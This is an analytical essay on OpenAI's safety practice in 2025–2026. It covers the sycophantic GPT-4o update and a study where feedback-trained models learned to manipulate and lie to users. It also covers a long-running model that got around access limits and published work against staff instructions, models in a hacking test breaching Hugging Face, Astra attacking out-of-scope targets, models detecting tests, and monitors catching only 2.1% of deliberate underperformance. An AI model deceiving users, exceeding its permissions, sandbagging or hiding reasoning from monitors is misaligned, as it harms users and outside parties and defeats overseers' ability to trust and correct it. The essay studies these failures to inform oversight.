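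The general danger of sycophancy was well known. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, but none of its tests before launch tracked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

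Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same training method in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The model behaved almost entirely well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use in therapy-like conversations and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them and misbehaved mainly with them.

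That experiment also makes it less certain that a sycophancy test would have solved OpenAI's problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised the same doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), asking what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. They would probably have caught the April update, because it flattered nearly everybody, but they might well have missed a model that flattered only one user in fifty.

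OpenAI's tests had this gap because the company saw safety mainly as a matter of stopping malicious users, such as someone looking for help with a weapon. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with that threat. Staff also tracked problems like deception and made-up facts, but mainly to measure progress. According to the blog post *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), this focus makes it less surprising that OpenAI was unprepared for a subtle and potentially harmful change in a model's behavior.

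OpenAI did learn some things it could not easily have known. Nobody seems to have predicted that several changes that each looked like an improvement would combine so badly. The company also wrote that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. But it had seen the problem before on a smaller scale. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some of its users became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology responded to questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

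On balance, the problem with the April update was mostly that OpenAI overruled a warning. Staff had noticed the problem before launch, and release mainly added enough complaints to outweigh the favorable numbers. The changes OpenAI promised afterward fit this reading, since most apply before release. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let unfavorable hands-on reviews block a launch even when users liked a model, and sometimes try new versions on volunteers first.

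OpenAI had to weigh those promises against the goals that had caused the trouble. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What a month-long study could and couldn't show

Some of the best early evidence about emotional harm came from a trial with recruited participants. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and also analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 existing users. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT's humanlike voice affected people's well-being. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use it more.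 The researchers had not expected this result, so controlled trials can produce surprises too.

The trial of 981 people was too small to reliably detect rarer problems. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of real conversations and found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the trial would be expected to include 0.7 cases, with only about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same rate comes to 560,000 people. Many of them might have shown the same signs if they had never used a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure harm. But OpenAI can use it to estimate how many vulnerable people its product has to handle safely, which a company couldn't have estimated well from a few hundred volunteers.

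This supports learning from wide use, but it is weaker support for OpenAI's approach, because the company made this count almost three years after launching ChatGPT. It could have started looking much earlier, with far fewer users.

### The long-running model of 2026

The long-running model that OpenAI paused and then restored in 2026 is better evidence that tests miss things, because the company's July account doesn't mention overruling any warning. Inside the company, the model did things that none of the existing tests had revealed. It sometimes got around restrictions on what it could reach, and it once published work outside the company after staff had told it to share that work only internally.

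OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked for much shorter periods. Many of its safeguards also checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved. It has little opportunity to do this in a short test.

After pausing access, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model followed them for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. To check the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more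 misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

The replay is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI gave no counts and a model that repeats a task doesn't always repeat its misbehavior. The company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring limited access and publishing the account, but that is a short time if serious attempts are rare.

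None of these lessons came from public release, and some came from activity that most people wouldn't call use. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model, and the model published its work without permission. The task was longer and more open-ended than those in the standard tests, which suggests that better tests could have found the same fault.

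Even a company's internal tests are not fully contained. Several outsiders had used the published work in their own work before OpenAI took it down. That caused no damage, but the Hugging Face breach, which also began in an internal test, did.

OpenAI applied the lesson to its next major model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before it could work as a coding agent throughout the company. OpenAI then based its monitoring of customers' use on the system it had built for staff.

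### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that could catch many faults before staff or customers encounter them. Williams and Carroll, who had led the 2024 experiment on thumbs-up ratings, also worked on it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how it works.

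To test a new model before release, OpenAI takes a real conversation with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user once asked ChatGPT to look up a train fare, the new model gets the same request, and a separate model checks whether the reply invents a fare and pretends to have looked it up. OpenAI repeats this with many thousands of conversations to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. It also runs an automated audit for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed. After the release, staff grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

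The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content, lies about using tools, and encouragement of emotional dependence.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

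| What the researchers compared | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half | 12 right | Difficult prompts: 7 right |
| Direction of change, all 27 cases | 20 right | Difficult prompts: 16 right |
| Forecast rate for GPT-5.4, 9 kinds of banned content | Closer in 6 | Difficult prompts: closer in 3 |
| Forecast rate for GPT-5.4, all 20 kinds of misbehavior | Closer in 11 | Assuming no change: closer in 9 |
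| Forecast rate for GPT-5.4, 11 kinds that changed by at least half | Closer in 8 | Assuming no change: closer in 3 |

("Changed by at least half" means that the higher rate was at least 1.5 times the lower one.)

The best-known result is in the first row. The Decoder reported that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time (12 out of 13), but that figure covers only banned content and only large changes. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the difficult prompts. Restricting the figure to large changes is reasonable because they matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large.

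Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior no better than assuming they would match its predecessor's. That assumption was a good guess because many kinds of misbehavior were about as common in both models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

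The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT. Engineers can probably reduce those differences.

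Another error is more troubling after the GPT-4o affair. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage harmful emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, a small improvement on the previous model's 12.6. The actual rate was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous model's. The method may be poorly suited to this kind of harm because it tests only one new reply at a time. The old model wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so the result can't show how a person would change after weeks with the new one. In early experiments, though, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the researchers' estimates.

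The team also made some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, just before the launch, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so hindsight couldn't influence the revised forecasts, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to launch.

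### Models that recognize a test

Replayed conversations also reduce the risk that a model will behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of the material from each group of traditional tests as a test. It classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% rate for real ones.

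The advantage seems smaller for agents that do long coding tasks. These agents read files, run programs and contact other services, and OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems just to see what goes wrong. Instead, another model generates the responses that the agent would have received. OpenAI simulated Astra this way on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and in 9.6% of them Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which was done by several earlier models.

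In that simulation, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior 34 times and its predecessor 73 times. Astra still did better when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. These numbers are large enough to compare the two models, but a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would have had only about a 42% chance of appearing even once.

### Whether simulation reduces the need to release

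Simulating a release using records of earlier ones can probably reveal common faults in familiar kinds of use. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI discovered it without the simulation. When researchers later simulated that release, their audit found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before any customer did. This is only one example, found in hindsight, and the fault was fairly frequent. But it shows that developers can learn some things from records of earlier releases that they seemed able to learn only by releasing the new model.

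OpenAI can forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave by replaying conversations from the millions of people who talked to GPT-5.2. In one sense the method is a product of iterative deployment, since a company that had never released a model would have no such conversations.

The method needs far less release than ChatGPT provides, so it doesn't show that OpenAI needs to release as widely as it does. The researchers used only about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. Twenty thousand people, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would produce that many if they had ten conversations each. A smaller group might be less typical of the public, though, and it would contain fewer of the unusual people whom a company most needs to learn about.

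A developer could also use conversations that someone else collected. The researchers repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and explicitly agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This lets outsiders check a company's models without its private data, though less accurately. OpenAI found in a companion study that the forecasts were worst where people's use had changed most since the WildChat conversations took place, especially in technical work and tasks for agents.

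Old conversations are least useful when a model can do something new. OpenAI had no record of people giving a model several days of independent work, so it could not have replayed one to learn how the long-running model would behave. Mowshowitz's phase changes pose the same problem, because people will ask a much more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor. In such cases, a developer still has to learn from closely watched trials, starting with few users.

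The method also can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 9.5% chance of including it. ChatGPT's users would soon have enough conversations to reveal it, but if the failure is catastrophic, that would be too late to prevent the harm. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks on its models.

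Better forecasts alone would not have stopped the April 2025 update. If the simulation had existed, a grader told to look for flattery would probably have found plenty. But staff had already found it, and managers trusted the user ratings more. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts and later report how accurate they were. If OpenAI had published a forecast of increased flattery that April, it could still have launched the update, but the public would have known that the company had been warned.

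## Whether the thresholds held OpenAI back in 2026

No threshold covered GPT-4o's flattery, so OpenAI's managers were free to overrule the staff who disliked it. The Preparedness Framework does track hacking. In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the company had to work out what its own rules required while its competitors kept selling.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the launch

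In July, other OpenAI models taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous during OpenAI's own testing than they would have been in its products.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower and more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training.

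On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded from the first results that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework requires.

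The public learned of the two-week pause only on August 18, when OpenAI also disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff were meanwhile doing smaller-scale training to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. They restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's best evidence came from tests in which its security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the defenses of a widely used web browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

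If OpenAI had wanted to get around its own rule, it could have argued for rating Astra High rather than Critical. One definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI gave detailed results for only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

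### The terms of the release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, but only over a matter of days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model went first to customers in the Daybreak security program, then to a select group, and then into broad release. Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following week. A week after the launch, OpenAI's page for business customers, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed it as available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding agent Codex and through the API.

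As planned, OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for testers and, later, members of Daybreak Blue. The table uses figures from the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the launch, to show how the share of tasks each model completed varied with the kind of access.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Astra, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
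|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Carry out an authorized mock attack | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

These limits are strict, but nearly the same as those on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. The rules for High models had already separated ordinary customers from trusted ones.

The larger change was that OpenAI extended to customers the kind of monitoring it had built for its own staff. An automated system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be doing something the user didn't ask for. The system doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but can't stop the task.

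OpenAI soon found further uses for Astra. On September 29 it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. In November it launched a specialized version for security work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes this version as built to keep vulnerability research "in scope".

### What the framework changed and what the breach changed

OpenAI's own statements make it possible to roughly separate what the company did that summer because of the framework from what it did because of the breach. The two are easy to confuse because the breach and the Critical finding came so close together.

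| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The breach |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The breach |
| Monitored all training and tests that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The breach |
| Extended that monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools | The Critical finding |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The Critical finding |
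| Encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them | The Critical finding |
| Held back the largest planned training run | Apparently both |
| Strengthened Astra's safeguards before release | The Critical finding, with lessons from the breach |

The second row needs a qualification. In its August statement, OpenAI introduced the two-week pause after describing both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. In September, it wrote more specifically that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to secure its research systems. On that account, the summer's most widely noticed pause was a response to an accident, and no threshold required it.

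OpenAI had published a warning about models with dangerous hacking abilities in 2023 and had tested for them ever since, yet it discovered the weaknesses in its own research systems when its models broke into another company. It learned about them through trial and error, partly at the expense of an outsider who was harmed. OpenAI acted sooner under the threshold, adding protections for Astra before anyone had reported harm from it. But it was applying the rule just after an accident had shown why it was needed, so the episode is weak evidence of how strictly OpenAI would have applied it without one.

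OpenAI said the larger runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. The delay slowed the company's progress towards its next models, but may not have delayed the version that went on sale on September 3.

### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of research jobs were still paused, and the company was moving safety work to the new systems first.

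Its one cost figure was for monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work. It leaves out the original training of a model on text, engineers' time and the sales that OpenAI lost by waiting, so it doesn't show what share of the company's budget went on safety.

The money pays for several layers of checks. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, at any hour, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

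Constellation Research also noticed commercial harm, writing that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. This makes it more believable that OpenAI gave something up by delaying, but it also gave the company a strong reason to keep the delays short.

### What the safety tests leave open

Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that made forbidden hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4–94.4% for Astra and 53.9–64.1% for Sol, so the difference is far too large to be chance.

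But the comparison is biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI told other AI models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in the same set of tests, which reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts more than how Sol behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra's high score is unlikely to be mere memorization.

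The test also can't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed, because it used a fixed list of prompts and a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). Real attempts aren't independent, however, and OpenAI ran the test without the product's filters and account checks. Those safeguards should stop many of the requests that the model lets through.

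Tests of the whole system were more encouraging. Four private security firms, which had more information than ordinary users, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company took measures against them, but nobody knows how many remain.

Preventing misuse could not solve the whole problem, since the Hugging Face breach had involved no malicious user. OpenAI built a test that gave a model extremely hard hacking tasks and the chance to take a shortcut by attacking a system outside its assignment. At maximum effort, Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that it had not trained Astra on this particular scenario.

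The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a similar test, with less reassuring results. It put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. No real systems were involved, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave better when the targets are real. It might also mistake a real target for a simulated one, and the institute noted that other companies' models had made that mistake in earlier incidents.

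Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. At maximum effort, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under those conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

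Monitoring is supposed to cover the remaining risk, and its results were mixed. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the forbidden system, a monitor that could see all its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a coding test and hide that it was doing so, the first layer of the monitoring system caught 2.1% of cases. Deliberate failure is harder to detect than an attack, which leaves traces, because it looks a lot like honest failure. This weakness affects the thresholds because OpenAI relied on tests like these to rate Astra below High for AI self-improvement. There is no evidence that Astra underperformed on them without being told to, but OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't have reliably detected such underperformance.

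### Whether the release was ever in doubt

The threshold caused some delay, since OpenAI stopped work it would otherwise have continued. The company told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI also chose the stricter rating when it could have argued for the milder one.

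But the Critical finding can't have delayed Astra by more than 27 days, the time between the announcement on August 7 and the launch. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish and test the model anyway. Even 27 days is far less than the wait for the full GPT-2.

OpenAI also never quite had to obey its strictest rule, which halts development of a Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards. In August, it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it let work that met the new requirements continue. When it formally designated the model Critical, it had the safeguards ready and declared them sufficient in the same announcement. The company was more careful in early August than the rule strictly required. But because it announced the rating and the clearance together, outsiders never saw a period when a model had been rated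 Critical and might not be cleared.

Axios reported on August 10, three days after the warning, that OpenAI would eventually release Astra. This is the best evidence that the company saw the question as when and on what terms to release the model. Critics in the press took it that way too. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, said that the company "releases it anyway because it took 'years of research and big bets'". The "because" is unfair, since OpenAI uses similar words on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, to describe the work that went into the model, not to justify releasing it. OpenAI justified the release by saying that the safeguards were good enough.

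Safeguards can be meaningful even when a release is already planned, just as building inspections are useful even though most new buildings eventually pass. But a building inspector works for someone other than the builder and applies a standard the builder didn't write. OpenAI's own advisory group and leadership judged Astra's safeguards. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no power under the framework to refuse the release.

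Anthropic thought a pause was unnecessary, but it can't have objected to every kind of slowdown, because its chief executive joined the call for a slower pace that September. The disagreement shows that a voluntary threshold settles little outside the company that adopts it. OpenAI gave up several weeks of research while its rivals gained time by carrying on, and it got little benefit in return if Anthropic was right. Without a common test, the public can't learn much from either company's choice about which was safer, and OpenAI also had a breach of its own to deal with.

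On balance, the record supports a modest claim for the framework. It made OpenAI change how it developed Astra, contributed to a delay of at most four weeks, and led to closer supervision of the finished product. There is no sign that it ever put the release itself in doubt. Stronger evidence that a launch can fail came at the start of October, when OpenAI shelved an Astra launch after failed safety tests. (This was presumably a later version, since the first had been on sale for a month.)

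### Proof before training continues

OpenAI's public statements changed faster than its rules. In August it wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. After Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for slowdowns and common safety standards, arguing that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

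In late September, OpenAI was reported to have paused training again. Astra was already on sale, so the pause can't have been to prepare for its launch. A second pause so soon also makes the first look less like a one-off response to an embarrassing accident.

The same month, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write safety cases before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer states a claim, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training", then gives the evidence for it and explains why that evidence is enough. A reviewer can challenge any part of the argument, which is hard to do with a general assurance that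 the company takes safety seriously.

The idea of applying the method to training dates back to at least 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as part of development. In 2026, a leading developer also proposed applying the method to training, after its own models had caused damage before any release.

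A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished model because the model that will emerge from training doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Developers have to argue from smaller models or from earlier stages of the same run, which may mislead them. For example, OpenAI found that Astra, unlike previous models, became markedly better during reinforcement learning at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. This skill could help a model hide misbehavior from monitors, so a safety case that relied on reading Astra's reasoning might have become unsound during the run. Developers would need to keep renewing such a case as training continued.

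On November 30, OpenAI went further and called for shared limits among developers and for proof, before each further step, that safeguards work. Shared limits would address what is missing from Sacks's advice to slow down alone. They would also remove much of the reason for the framework's clause letting OpenAI lower its own requirements when a rival releases something dangerous. That clause still applies until other developers accept the limits.

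### How far the burden of proof has moved

OpenAI now accepts that its most dangerous systems should be proven safe before the next step is taken. This is a clear change from March 2025, when OpenAI emphasized learning from deployment. It also goes beyond the 2025 framework, under which someone must first find that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the safety-case proposal, anyone who wants to continue a major training run would have to argue that it is safe, whether or not a danger had been found.

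OpenAI still learns by trial, because most of its proof consists of trials. During the August hold, staff trained smaller models and watched how they behaved before restarting the large run. In Wildavsky's terms, the company still samples the unknown in small doses, but it now runs more of these trials in the laboratory and wants to see the results before increasing the dose. It still corrects ordinary faults after release.

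OpenAI left much of its new policy undefined. It restarted its large training run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't publish a pass mark that outsiders could use to check whether the run had met them. In the system card, it promised not to accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it didn't say what the limit was. In April, Altman wrote of problems being "sufficiently solved" before the company went on, and he didn't define that phrase either.

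It is also unclear what counts as a step. If it means each new generation of models, OpenAI would have to produce a proof a few times a year. If it means each large increase in computing power or each new kind of access, OpenAI could have to produce one every week, and staff might start to treat the proofs as a formality. A narrow definition would also let a company divide one dangerous step into several that each look harmless.

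The choice of judge matters most. Feakins and colleagues describe an argument that has to be defensible, which presumes someone who can challenge it. For Astra, OpenAI wrote the internal safeguards report, assessed it and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. Some secrecy is sensible here, but an outside reviewer could read the full report in confidence, as the experts who checked OpenAI's biological threat scenarios did. OpenAI would not have to wait for Congress or its rivals before giving such a reviewer the power to stop a training run. As of early December, it had not announced that it would do so.
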